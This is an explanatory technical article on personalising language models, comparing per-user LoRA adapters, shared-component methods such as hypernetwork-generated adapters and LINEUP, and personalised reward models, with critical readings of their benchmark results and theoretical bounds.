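Overfitting is a second problem, because an adapter with millions of parameters can easily memorise a few dozen records. The usual sign is that the loss keeps falling on the training records but rises on the user's other records. Otsuka and colleagues stopped training at that point.

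Overfitting to recent topics is harder to spot. If Joel spent March planning a new kitchen, his adapter may use kitchens as examples when he asks about tax. It could even score better on his next few questions as a result, since many will be about the kitchen too. A developer can check for this by scoring answers on familiar and unfamiliar topics separately, and by looking for recent topics in answers where they don't belong.

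Tastes also change, but OPPU fits one adapter to the whole history, so a preference that Marta dropped two years ago counts as much as one she formed last week. A sign of this problem is that accuracy declines as the adapter gets older. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that interests shift and conflict over time. They describe their experiment with dissimilar records as a test of "behavior shift", but it doesn't establish how well OPPU handles changing tastes, because a record can be on a different subject and still reflect the same taste. Giving old records less weight may help, but the developer has to choose how quickly to discount them, and each update takes another training run.

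### Swapping adapters between users

An adapter can also improve a user's results without learning anything about the user. Otsuka and colleagues warn that training on a small amount of one person's dialogue tends to teach the style of the dataset. So they first adapted their model to half of everyone's training data and used the other half for the private adapters.

Their results show that an average score can be misleading. On transcripts of speed dates, one shared model that received each user's ID in the prompt scored higher than private adapters on similarity to people's real replies (0.566 against 0.518), but it did so by generating replies typical of speed dates in general. When the researchers asked every user's version the same personality questions, only 4% of the shared model's answers were distinct, compared with 35% for the private adapters.

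A swap separates the two kinds of learning. The developer trains one adapter on Marta's history and another on Joel's, then tests both on Marta's questions. Joel's adapter shows how much Marta gains from extra practice at the task, and any further gain from her own adapter is specific to her. Geyko and colleagues ran this control on film tagging:

| Gain in accuracy, in points | Averaged over questions | Averaged over users |
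|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on the user's own history | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Adapter trained on another user's history | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 11.5 | 2.0 |

For the average user, two thirds of the three-point gain depends on their own history, and the other third would have come from anyone's. A developer who skipped the swap would credit all three points to personalisation.

An adapter made from someone else's texts can perform worse than a shared one, which is a sign that adapters carry something personal. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* tests adapters that a second network generates from a user's texts. Adapters made from the user's own texts scored 34.1 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, compared with 33.1 for a single shared adapter and 31.9 for adapters made from someone else's texts.

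When a user's adapter is compared with another user's, the result depends on who the other user is. If Marta calls half of all films comedies, her adapter may predict her labels better than Joel's does just by answering "comedy" more often. That is a real fact about Marta, but a single line in the prompt could state it. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* therefore compares each user's history with those of random users and users with matching labels. It tests whether the correction that a history suggests also reduces the error on new questions, rather than swapping whole adapters. On film tagging and news categories, a user's own history did better than those from either group, even after the researchers removed the average effect of each label. This suggests that histories contain more than a person's favourite tags.

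### Starting again for each new user

A private adapter is fitted to one person, and OPPU has no way to use it for anyone else. If Joel joins after Marta, he gets the merged task model, which reflects what the training users had in common. He gets nothing from Marta's adapter, even if their tastes are identical, so he needs his own records and training run. OPPU's results therefore show that the procedure works for new people with long histories from the same population, but not that a trained adapter works for anyone else.

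Adapting to a user from a new group is even harder, because the task model has learned the habits of the people whose data it was trained on. If habits differ in the user's country, the adapter has to correct for the difference with a few dozen records. None of these experiments held out a group, so they don't measure how much accuracy such a user would lose.

Training every adapter from scratch also looks wasteful. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* used the adapters of some OPPU users to find the 32 directions, out of 4,096, that best described the adapters' effect on each matrix's output. Those directions accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, while random directions accounted for under 1%. A new user's adapter may therefore not need to learn the directions from scratch, though users' adapters can still differ in how far they move along each one.

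## Producing adapters for new users from shared components

If individual users' adapters are largely the same, a developer can train the common part once and fit only the remainder to each new user. A new user such as Joel would then need a shorter history and little or no separate training. Developers have tried assembling a new user's adapter from pieces of other people's, generating it with a second network, and adjusting shared components with a few numbers specific to that user.

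### How much of an adapter is personal

The overlap figures at the end of the last section come from *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, from October 2026, which calculates them from the energy of each adapter's update D = BA. The energy, written ‖D‖², is the sum of the squares of all the entries in D. The measurement has three steps:

1. Take the private adapters of one group of users and scale every update to the same energy, so that users with large updates don't dominate.
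2. Find the 32 output directions, out of 4,096, that capture as much of this energy as possible, and make them the columns of a matrix Q.
3. For a user outside the group, calculate

coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

Multiplying by Qᵀ keeps only the part of the update that moves the output along the 32 shared directions. If an update moves the output 3 units along a shared direction and 4 units along some other direction, its energy is 9 + 16 = 25 and its coverage is 9/25, or 36%.

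Average coverage was 54.1% on film tagging, 62.0% on tweets, 62.1% on news categories and 67.9% on paper titles. The 0.78% for random directions is 32 divided by 4,096. Removing the directions of the task adapter that all these users started from hardly changed the result, so that adapter does not explain the overlap.

Much of the overlap has little to do with individual users, though. The researchers also pooled the users' training examples, assigned them at random to pseudo-users, and trained an adapter for each. Directions from these adapters still covered 37.7% to 53.6% of real users' updates. Any two adapters trained on film tags will therefore be similar to some degree, and only the remaining 14 to 21 percentage points of overlap depend on keeping each person's records together.

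High coverage also doesn't guarantee good predictions. The uncovered part of Joel's update may matter most to him, and the right distance to move along a shared direction can differ between questions. The researchers took eight shared directions and estimated how much strengthening each would help or hurt on a given question. On news categories, the resulting rankings of the directions had an average correlation of 0.40 between two questions from the same user and 0.06 between questions from different users. On film tagging, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.01, so a direction that helps with one of Marta's films may not help with the next.

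### Assembling pieces of other users' adapters

Per-Pcs, short for Personalized Pieces, is a 2024 system by Tan, Liu and Jiang that reuses existing adapters directly:

1. Choose a varied set of users, called sharers, and train a private adapter for each.
2. Split every adapter into pieces, one for each layer, and train a small gate for each piece that scores how well it suits a given input.
3. Put all the pieces and gates into a common pool.
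4. Run a new user's history through the model, use the gates to select the best pieces for each layer, and combine them into an adapter.

Joel's adapter might combine a piece of Marta's adapter in one layer with a piece of a stranger's in the next. His history guides the selection of pieces, but no adapter is trained on it. The pool is limited to pieces of the sharers' adapters, so if no sharer comes from Joel's country, he gets the nearest match from elsewhere.

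Per-Pcs did poorly when *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* compared it with private adapters. On film tagging, accuracy was 47.0% with the shared task model, 50.3% with Per-Pcs and 61.9% with private adapters. On the other four tasks, Per-Pcs improved on the shared model by 0.005 or less. These results call for some caution because the paper proposes a rival method. An adapter assembled by Per-Pcs also takes up as much space as a trained one, with 8.4 million parameters per user in this comparison.

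### Writing an adapter from a profile

Profile-to-PEFT, the system in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, has no pool of adapters. It uses a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output is the weights of another network:

1. The language model summarises the user's history, and a search adds the two past records most relevant to the current question. If the dataset already has a written profile, the system uses that instead.
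2. A frozen embedding model turns this text into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. The system attaches two learned codes to the vector. One identifies a layer of the language model, and the other identifies a weight matrix within that layer.
4. The hypernetwork converts the result into the matrices A and B for that position. It does this for all positions at once, which produces a complete LoRA adapter of rank 8.

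Training splits each user's records at a time t and minimises

loss(θ) = average over users of L(base model + G_θ(profile before t); records from t onwards)

where G_θ is the hypernetwork with weights θ, and L is the usual finetuning loss. The hypernetwork writes an adapter from Marta's earlier records, and the loss measures how well the adapted model predicts her later ones. Training then adjusts the hypernetwork, not the adapter. It needs no examples of good adapters, and it favours adapters that work on records outside the profile.

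The hypernetwork generates an adapter in 0.57 seconds, while training one takes about 19 to 23 seconds. Training the hypernetwork took seven and a half hours on a server with eight graphics processors, so it saves time overall only after about 1,450 users.

### Steering shared components with a few numbers

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* proposes a system called LINEUP, which trains just eight numbers for each user. It first learns a bank of 32 shared factors, each of which is a small LoRA adapter of rank 4. No factor belongs to a particular person, because LINEUP trains the whole bank jointly on many users. For a new user, it then works as follows:

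1. Convert the user's history into a vector and use it to score the factors. Keep the best 4 for classification and ratings, or the best 16 for writing tasks.
2. Adjust the scores to suit the current question, and add up the four best factors in proportion to their scores.
3. Estimate an eight-number code c from the same history vector.
4. Refine c with ten training steps on the user's own records, leaving everything else frozen.

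The code shifts the model's hidden representation h in one to three of the middle layers:

h′ = h + Vc

V is a shared matrix with eight columns, and each of the eight numbers in the code c controls how far to move along one learned direction. At two bytes per number, a code takes 16 bytes. A million codes would take 16 megabytes, plus 151 megabytes for the shared parameters, while a million OPPU adapters would take 8.4 terabytes.

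The results below are for OPPU's test users, who are new to the shared components but have unusually long histories. The metrics are accuracy for film tagging and news categories, average error in stars for product ratings, and ROUGE-1 for the last three rows.

| Task | Shared task model | One retrieved record | Private adapter | Per-Pcs | Profile-to-PEFT | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tagging | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 50.3% | 52.1% | 64.5% |
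| News categories | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | Not run | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.152 |
| News headlines | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.187 | 0.213 | 0.222 |
| Paper titles | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.482 | 0.518 | 0.564 |
| Tweets | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.522 | 0.548 | 0.594 |

LINEUP has the best score on every task, though it beats PerFit by only 0.4 percentage points on news categories. However, the retrieval baseline is weak because it adds only one record to the prompt. With the same base model, the four-record prompts in Tan and colleagues' original experiments scored one point higher than LINEUP on news categories and about two points lower on film tagging.

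The eight numbers contribute little. Without them, LINEUP does no training on the user, yet it still beats private adapters, scoring 63.4% on film tagging and 0.549 on paper titles. The choice of factors matters far more. Accuracy on film tagging falls to 58.5% if the choice ignores the current question, and to 49.7% if LINEUP draws each user's candidate factors at random. Random factors may also combine badly for reasons unrelated to the user, so giving LINEUP another person's history would be a cleaner test.

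LINEUP trains eight numbers per user, but it also needs the user's history, or at least a vector made from it, to choose factors for each question.

LINEUP also works with very short histories. The researchers tested it on the same users but hid all except their earliest records. With one record, LINEUP scored 80.6% on news categories, compared with 79.3% for a private adapter and 82.2% for LINEUP with the full history. On headlines, it scored 0.219 with one record and 0.222 with the full history. One headline can't reveal much about a journalist's style, so most of the gain over the shared model's 0.186 probably comes from components that improve headlines for everyone.

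Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, place the personal part inside a shared adapter instead. PLUME first trains one LoRA adapter, BA, on everyone's data. It then inserts a small square matrix C for each user, so that the update becomes

BCA + a small private correction

A picks out features of the input, B turns them into changes to the output, and C determines how strongly each feature drives each change for this user. With a shared rank of 64, C has 4,096 entries for each weight matrix. The private correction is needed because C can only recombine directions already in B.

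PLUME roughly matches OPPU's private adapters on five writing tasks. On abstracts, for example, its ROUGE-1 score is 0.417 and OPPU's is 0.415. The full version stores 11.4 million parameters per user, and a compressed version stores 3.7 million. Li and colleagues report a saving of more than 90%, but they compare PLUME with a rank-64 version of OPPU that has 168 million. Even the compressed version is only slightly smaller than OPPU's usual rank-8 adapter, which has 4.2 million.

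Removing C also hurt performance less than removing either part of the private correction in the compressed version. This suggests that recombining shared directions is not enough for these tasks. The experiment does not test new users, because the shared adapter was also trained on earlier records from the 200 people in the test. A developer could freeze A and B and fit the rest to a new user, but the accuracy of that approach is unknown.

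### Testing on users unlike those in training

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* most directly tests whether a shared component works for new users. It uses ten tasks from LaMP and its long-text counterpart, LongLaMP, with two sets of new users for each task. Most sets have 200 users, but the smallest has 32.

The random set represents the whole population. To build it, the researchers turned each user's profile into a vector, clustered the vectors, and sampled from each cluster in proportion to its size.

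For the dissimilar set, they looked for clusters that were small and far from the rest, scoring each by

distance from other clusters / (1 + number of users in the cluster)

The paper's "out-of-distribution" test set contains the highest-scoring clusters that fit in it. Each cluster was held out whole, so no training user came from the same cluster as a test user.

The table gives averages over three classification tasks and six writing tasks, and lists product ratings separately. The shared adapter uses no information about the user. The first prompt contains a summary of the user's history and two retrieved records, and the second contains as much of the history as fits.

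| Measure | Test users | Shared adapter | Summary in prompt | Full history in prompt | Private adapter | Profile-to-PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | Random | 52.2% | 56.5% | 57.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Classification accuracy | Dissimilar | 53.6% | 56.2% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 58.1% |
| Rating error (lower is better) | Random | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.344 | 0.281 | 0.383 |
| Rating error (lower is better) | Dissimilar | 0.410 | 0.378 | 0.290 | 0.198 | 0.258 |
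| Writing, ROUGE-1 | Random | 0.295 | 0.312 | 0.310 | 0.301 | 0.322 |
| Writing, ROUGE-1 | Dissimilar | 0.295 | 0.329 | 0.334 | 0.305 | 0.326 |

The benefit of a generated adapter largely holds for dissimilar users. Classification accuracy is 5.8 percentage points higher than with the shared adapter for random users and 4.5 points higher for dissimilar ones. On writing, the gain is 0.027 for random users and 0.031 for dissimilar ones.

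But the full history in the prompt gains ground. It beats the generated adapter on three of the ten tasks for random users and on six for dissimilar ones. The results for dissimilar users on the individual tasks were:

| Task | Shared adapter | Summary in prompt | Full history in prompt | Private adapter | Profile-to-PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation | 56.1% | 60.0% | 59.2% | 55.6% | 57.6% |
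| News categories | 60.0% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| Film tagging | 44.7% | 46.4% | 47.9% | 47.1% | 54.3% |
| News headlines | 0.184 | 0.176 | 0.198 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| Paper titles | 0.470 | 0.448 | 0.495 | 0.468 | 0.481 |
| Tweets | 0.393 | 0.449 | 0.479 | 0.379 | 0.473 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.288 | 0.323 | 0.321 | 0.326 | 0.301 |
| Posts on a topic | 0.268 | 0.287 | 0.280 | 0.209 | 0.284 |
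| Product reviews | 0.170 | 0.292 | 0.234 | 0.247 | 0.220 |

Profile-to-PEFT beats the other methods only on film tagging and headlines. Its average accuracy is the highest because of its lead on film tagging, but that lead depends on the base model. With a 3-billion-parameter model instead of the 7-billion one, using the full history scored 47.6% on film tagging, while using the generated adapter scored 43.0%.

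The two prompts were also at a disadvantage because they were used with a model that hadn't been trained on the tasks. Prompting plausibly works better for unfamiliar users because it gives the model their actual records instead of relying on a mapping learned from other people. But it is slower. For the dissimilar users, answering with the full history took about 390 milliseconds per question, compared with 29 for the generated adapter.

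The comparison with private adapters is less informative. Profile-to-PEFT beats them here on average, but *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* found that private adapters did better on five of six tasks. That test used people with long histories, which favours private training, and it started each private adapter from a model that had already learned the task. The hypernetwork paper's version of OPPU appears to train each adapter directly on the base model instead.

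Two checks on the dissimilar users test how much of the generated adapter's gain is personal, but their results differ. Classification accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.0% with what the researchers call a random user profile, and to 53.5% with a shuffled one. The shared adapter scored 53.6%, so the personal share of the gain could be anything from a quarter to all of it. On product ratings, more than half of the improvement over the shared adapter remained with either kind of wrong profile, so much of that improvement comes from predicting ratings better in general.

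### More users or more kinds of users

In the same paper, using all the training users instead of a fifth of them made almost no difference, but drawing training users from 50 clusters instead of 10 helped on every type of task. On classification with dissimilar users, the additional clusters raised F1, a score that balances missed labels against false ones, from about 0.508 to 0.560.

The shared adapter, which is not personalised, had an F1 of 0.527 on the same users, so a hypernetwork trained on only ten clusters of users did worse for unfamiliar people than no personalisation. Training on more clusters might also add users, but that can't explain the gain if extra users alone have almost no effect.

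For a developer, recruiting another thousand people who resemble the existing users is therefore probably a waste of money. Recruiting a few hundred from communities the data doesn't cover would be a better investment. The experiment supports this advice only indirectly, because its clusters are groups of similar profiles, not communities.

### Dissimilar users are not a new group

The dissimilar users in the "out-of-distribution" test differ less from the training users than the label suggests. They come from the same datasets, perform the same tasks and choose from the same tags. An isolated cluster in the film data might consist of people who tag nearly everything as dystopia. Their tagging is unusual, but they don't necessarily differ from the training users in country, age or religion.

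The dissimilar users also don't seem harder to predict. The unpersonalised base model classified 53.2% of their examples correctly, compared with 50.5% for random users. Private adapters learn nothing from the training population in this set-up, so they should do equally well on both sets if the sets differ only in similarity to that population. But their accuracy on news categories fell from 78.1% for random users to 55.8% for dissimilar users. Each set has only 32 users for this task, so differences between the sets may reflect those particular people more than generalisation.

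On the ten benchmark tasks, the system also builds its profile from each test user's history. Of the four tests described earlier, this is a demanding version of the one on new users with some history. It doesn't test a new group, and someone who has just signed up would have no records to summarise.

Two smaller experiments come closer to the case of a user known only by a description. Personal Reddit supplies attributes such as location, income and sex, and Empathetic Conversations supplies demographics and personality traits. Profile-to-PEFT wrote adapters from these descriptions, and GPT-4o rated the resulting answers for personalisation on a scale from 1 to 5:

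| Dataset | Dissimilar test users | Base model | Description in prompt | Shared adapter | Profile-to-PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 53 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic Conversations | 10 | 1.55 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.65 |

The generated adapters score highest in both experiments, but the scoring guide describes a score of 2 as minimal personalisation that remains mostly generic. On Personal Reddit, the shared adapter, which uses no information about the user, accounts for two thirds of the improvement over the base model. The other dataset has too few test users to support a conclusion, and neither experiment holds out a demographic group from training.

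### Learning a shared prompt instead

A developer who can't change a model's weights might try to learn a shared component as text. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, from September 2026, tested this with a system called MUSE. Its shared component is an instruction for turning any user's history into a persona, a short description of their preferences with some examples and rules. The model reads the persona before answering that user's questions.

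MUSE starts with a handwritten instruction and improves it by trial and error. It builds personas for a few of the 40 training users, collects the wrong answers, and has the same frozen model rewrite the instruction. The version that does best on 30 other users is then tested on 200 new users. The researchers also repeated the process with each training user's persona built from someone else's records.

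| Method | News categories (accuracy) | Product ratings (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Persona from a random user's history | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Persona, original instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Persona, improved instruction | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Persona, instruction improved on mismatched histories | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| 20 retrieved records, no persona | 79.0% | 0.250 |

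The improved instruction did slightly worse than the original on both tasks, but the differences between the three instructions are small enough to be due to chance. The rewriting mostly tidied the format and added general advice, such as giving more weight to stable preferences. Retrieved records did much better than every persona on product ratings, probably because a short description loses detail about how generously someone rates.

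The researchers argue that the rewriting failed because the score guiding it can't distinguish a user's own history from a stranger's. On the 30 validation users, personas from users' own histories scored 0.833 and those from other users' histories scored 0.800, a difference that was not statistically significant. But this check used only two questions per user, and its margin of error allows for a true difference of up to 11.7 percentage points. In the main test, personas from users' own histories beat those from random users by about 10 points. The score therefore seems to depend on whose history is used, and 30 users may be too few to guide the rewriting.

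This result is compatible with the findings on generated adapters. MUSE learned a single instruction from 40 people, while Profile-to-PEFT trained a network with about 300 million parameters on data from thousands of people. An instruction can only describe how to study a user, but a large network can also store what different kinds of users tend to want.

MUSE's control with mismatched histories would also be useful for adapters. A developer could train a second hypernetwork on profiles paired with other people's records. If its adapters worked as well for new users as those from the first hypernetwork, the first would have learned the task and nothing about the people.

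## Learning a reward function for each user

An adapter learns from texts and labels that a user produced, but most chatbot users provide little except choices between answers. A personalised reward model learns from those choices, and a developer can then use its scores to select answers or to train a policy. The reward model must first predict new choices, including those of people who were not in its training data. Whether more accurate scores then lead to better answers is a separate question.

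### How a score can depend on the user

The simplest design trains a separate reward model for each user, using only that user's choices. Dong and colleagues found this a strong baseline for known users, second only to a model that also learned from other people. But their users had thousands of recorded choices each, and a new user with ten provides almost no training data.

P-RLHF, a system by Li and colleagues, learns a vector for each user. The vector is a sum, e₀ + o_u, where e₀ represents what users have in common and o_u represents how user u differs. New users get just e₀ and any description they write of themselves. Dong and colleagues point out that the design has no built-in way to learn o_u from a few of a new user's choices.

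Variational preference learning (VPL) infers each user's vector instead of storing it. One network, the encoder, takes some of a user's past choices and outputs the vector, which is called a latent variable because it represents tastes nobody observed directly. A second network uses the vector to score answers. A new user needs no training run because the encoder can compute a vector from their choices, but it can only apply patterns it learned from other people. A related system, PAL, treats each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences.

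In 2025, three groups independently proposed much the same alternative, in which a user's reward is a weighted sum of features that all users share. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reward-feature model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) calls its version PReF, and the third version is called LoRe. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Meta Reward Modeling, which keeps the weighted sum but also trains the starting point from which each new user's weights are fitted.

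### The factorised reward

The weighted sum is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ is a network that turns a prompt x and an answer y into a short list of numbers, the features. It is the same for everyone. The vector w_u holds one weight per feature, which is positive if user u likes that feature and negative if they dislike it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the user prefers y₁ to y₂ is

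σ(w_u · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)]), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth. The first answer has one unit more detail and one unit less warmth than the second, so the feature difference is (1, −1). Joel's weights are (0.8, 0.3), so his reward difference is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and he has a 62% chance of preferring the first answer. Marta's weights are (−0.4, 0.9), so her reward difference is −0.4 − 0.9 = −1.3, and she has a 21% chance of preferring the first answer.

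Training adjusts φ and the weights of all the training users together to make their recorded choices as probable as possible, so nobody has to choose or name the features. Shenfeld and colleagues afterwards asked GPT-4 to describe the answers that scored highest and lowest on each learned feature. It produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which were close to the traits used to define the simulated users in that experiment.

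For a new user, the developer freezes φ and fits only w_u. This is logistic regression on the feature differences, a convex problem, so the fitting can't get stuck in a merely local optimum. With six features, the developer estimates only six numbers. A penalty on large weights keeps the estimates moderate when the user has made few choices.

Learning φ is harder, because many combinations of features and weights make the same predictions. For example, doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. PReF therefore begins with a table of users' judgments, with a row for each user and a column for each answer pair. Singular value decomposition finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in this table, and training then refines them. This works best when many people have judged the same pairs.

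PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. After each reply, it looks for the pair of answers whose predicted preference is most uncertain. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

Meta Reward Modeling rehearses the arrival of a new user during training:

1. Give a training user the shared starting weights w₀.
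2. Adjust the weights with one step of training on 10% of that user's choices.
3. Measure how well the adjusted weights predict the other 90%.
4. Change w₀ and φ so that this prediction improves.

Step 4 gives more influence to users whose choices are still hard to predict. The final weights w₀ are trained so that a single step from them tends to improve predictions of a user's choices, rather than to fit the average user.

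### Tastes that the features leave out

Ines, a new user, cares whether measurements are in metric units. Nobody in the training data cared about this, so φ was not trained to measure it. Two answers that differ only in their units therefore have the same features, and the difference between those features is (0, 0). The predicted probability that Ines would pick the metric answer is σ(w · 0) = 50% for every w. Even a hundred choices of the metric answer in a row would not change this prediction.

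A preference shared by all the training users can cause the same problem. Suppose they all value accuracy and metric units equally. The model can fit their choices with a single feature, accuracy plus metric units. Another new user values accuracy just as much but wants imperial units. If one answer scores one point higher than another on accuracy and one point lower on metric units, its true reward advantage for this user is 1 + 1 = 2, so the user has an 88% chance of preferring it. The two differences cancel out in the combined feature, so the model again predicts 50%, whatever weight that feature gets.

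The developer can fix this by retraining φ on people who differ in the relevant way, or by adding a feature by hand. The problem may be less severe in real networks, since a learned feature can happen to correlate with units, but the developer can't count on this.

An experiment by Barreto and colleagues shows that adapting a reward model to a new user depends heavily on the features it has learned. They simulated users who like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, for 8,192 possible users. They trained one reward model on pooled choices, without identifying who made each one, and then refitted its last layer to ten choices by each of 500 new users. The refitted model predicted these users' other choices no better than the original, because training on pooled choices had not produced features that separate one user from another. A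 reward-feature model, trained on the same kind of data with rater IDs attached, was right about 70% of the time after ten choices.

All 13 properties also mattered to the training users, so these 500 people, unlike Ines, had new combinations of familiar tastes.

### How many raters are needed

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the loss measured on the training data can be from the loss on the whole population. For a fixed model, m raters and n choices from each, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

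error ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies across one rater's choices, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies across raters. Collecting more choices from each rater shrinks only the V_within term of the bound, while adding raters shrinks all of it.

The proof depends on treating each rater, rather than each choice, as an independent observation. Each rater contributes one average loss, with variance V_between + V_within/n. The formula then follows from Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to differ from its expected value.

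For illustration, take V_within = 0.09, V_between = 0.01 and 95% confidence, with losses on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Raters | Choices per rater | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0.148 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.148 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.009 |

With only 20 raters, the bound doesn't improve no matter how many choices they make. For a fixed budget, the formula gives the best bound when as many people as possible make one choice each. A developer shouldn't follow that literally, because a single choice reveals very little about a rater's own weights, and training needs those weights to separate the features. A thousand raters making ten choices each would be more sensible.

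A second bound covers a model selected by training instead of a fixed one. It grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have selected. There are more possible personalised models than pooled ones, so personalised training can need more data. The extra data may be worth collecting if users disagree, because the best personalised model can then be much more accurate than the best pooled one, but it brings no benefit if everyone agrees.

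Both bounds assume that the raters are a random sample of future users, so neither gives any guarantee to a developer who recruits 10,000 raters in one country and launches in another.

### How different the raters must be

Having many raters does not help if they are too alike to reveal the features. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to establish exactly how much diversity a factorised reward requires.

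Suppose the training users have weights (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the learned features contain an error that adds 1 to the first feature and subtracts 1 from the second. The error cancels out for both users, so neither user's choices can reveal it. The choices of a user with weights (1, 0) would. Kang calls a population diverse enough if every feature error that would change somebody's best answer is visible to at least one user. This condition is met whenever the users' weight vectors span the whole feature space, which (1, 1) and (2, 2) do not because they point in the same direction.

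The theorem is about a system that serves a fixed, finite set of users, records their choices and refits its model after every round. Its regret is the reward that users lose when the answer it ranks first isn't their true favourite. With enough diversity, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Without that diversity, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any learning method in a broad class.

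Kang assumes that the factorised reward is correct and makes two other main assumptions. The set of candidate models must be closed and bounded, with scores that vary continuously. For every user and almost every prompt, the best answer must also beat all others by at least a fixed margin. The margin is a demanding assumption for text because two answers can differ by only a comma. Kang defends it as a convention that ignores differences too small for people to notice.

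The upper limit holds because, given diversity, any model that gets best answers wrong must also predict some choices measurably worse than the true model does. The chance that such a model still fits the data best shrinks exponentially as choices accumulate, so these chances add up to a finite total. For the lower limit, Kang constructs two possible true models that lead to almost the same choices but different best answers, so no method can tell them apart quickly.

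That construction is hard to reconcile with the margin. If two models' scores differ everywhere by less than half the margin, they must agree on every best answer. The first assumption prevents models from staying far apart in places as their average difference shrinks to zero, so that possibility doesn't seem to resolve the conflict. The two assumptions therefore appear to guarantee diversity by themselves, in which case the lower limit would never apply. A second theorem, on data collected in advance, supports this conclusion because it derives the fast learning rate from the same two assumptions without a diversity condition.

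The sufficient condition is still useful for checking whether the training users' fitted weights spread in every direction or whether some features are barely distinguishable. The theorem doesn't cover new users, though, and Kang's simulations test only the users who supplied the data. Even if the weights span the learned features, those features can't represent Ines's taste, which lies outside them.

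### Results on simulated newcomers

Most of the encouraging results for new users come from simulations. In the experiments with 13 text properties, the reward-feature model adapted well with 30 choices and gained only slightly from more. Its accuracy rose with the number of training raters, as the bound suggests. With at least 32 learned features, its accuracy hardly fell when users disagreed more.

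Barreto and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of each user's choices as examples in the prompt, and both models did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against prompting in general, because the models date from 2024 and a preference for adverbs is hard to guess from ten examples.

In a harder test, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as simulated users. They trained on the choices of all but one, then used 50 choices to fit the reward-feature model to the last. In most cases it matched or clearly beat the shared model. But they had removed every answer pair on which two or fewer simulated users dissented, and a shared model does best on those pairs.

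Each simulated user in PReF has two traits, such as a liking for concise answers, drawn from seven opposed pairs, which gives 84 possible users. The figures below are for users who were not in the training data, after 5, 10 and 20 replies. Shenfeld and colleagues call these figures win rates in one place and AUC-ROC in another. AUC-ROC measures how well scores rank the preferred answer first. Because the labels are inconsistent, the comparison between methods matters more than the absolute values.

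| Method | 5 replies | 10 replies | 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL is as good as PReF after five replies but stops improving after ten. A plausible reason is that PReF refits after each reply, while VPL's encoder compresses all the replies in a way it learned beforehand.

Dong and colleagues gave their systems 30, 100 or 300 choices by each new user. They compared a shared reward model, the same model after further training on the new user's choices, and the reward model of the existing user with the most similar preferences. Using the most similar user's model was only marginally better than using the shared one. They also tested Group Preference Optimization (GPO), a method designed for groups that learns to predict a choice from a few earlier ones. GPO was clearly the most accurate, and came close to individual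 reward models trained on the full dataset of about 100,000 pairs.

However, this test used only PersonalLLM's simulated users, who are unusually easy to generalise to and never contradict themselves. Thirty of their choices are far more informative than thirty from someone whose answers change from day to day.

### Results on real people

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, none of whom had contributed to the features. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF fitted each volunteer's weights to their first 15 comparisons. In the last 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was personalised with those weights. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

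The method succeeded with new people, even though its features came entirely from simulated users. But the study didn't show volunteers answers personalised for someone else. If most people prefer, for example, more elaborate answers than GPT-4o gives by default, another volunteer's weights might have worked nearly as well.

Two larger tests used PRISM, the dataset of conversations with 1,500 people. Cai and colleagues kept the 1,287 participants with at least six conversations and divided them at random into a seen half and an unseen half. They trained on half of each seen person's data, adapted to half of each unseen person's data, and tested on the rest. They repeated the procedure with 20 random splits.

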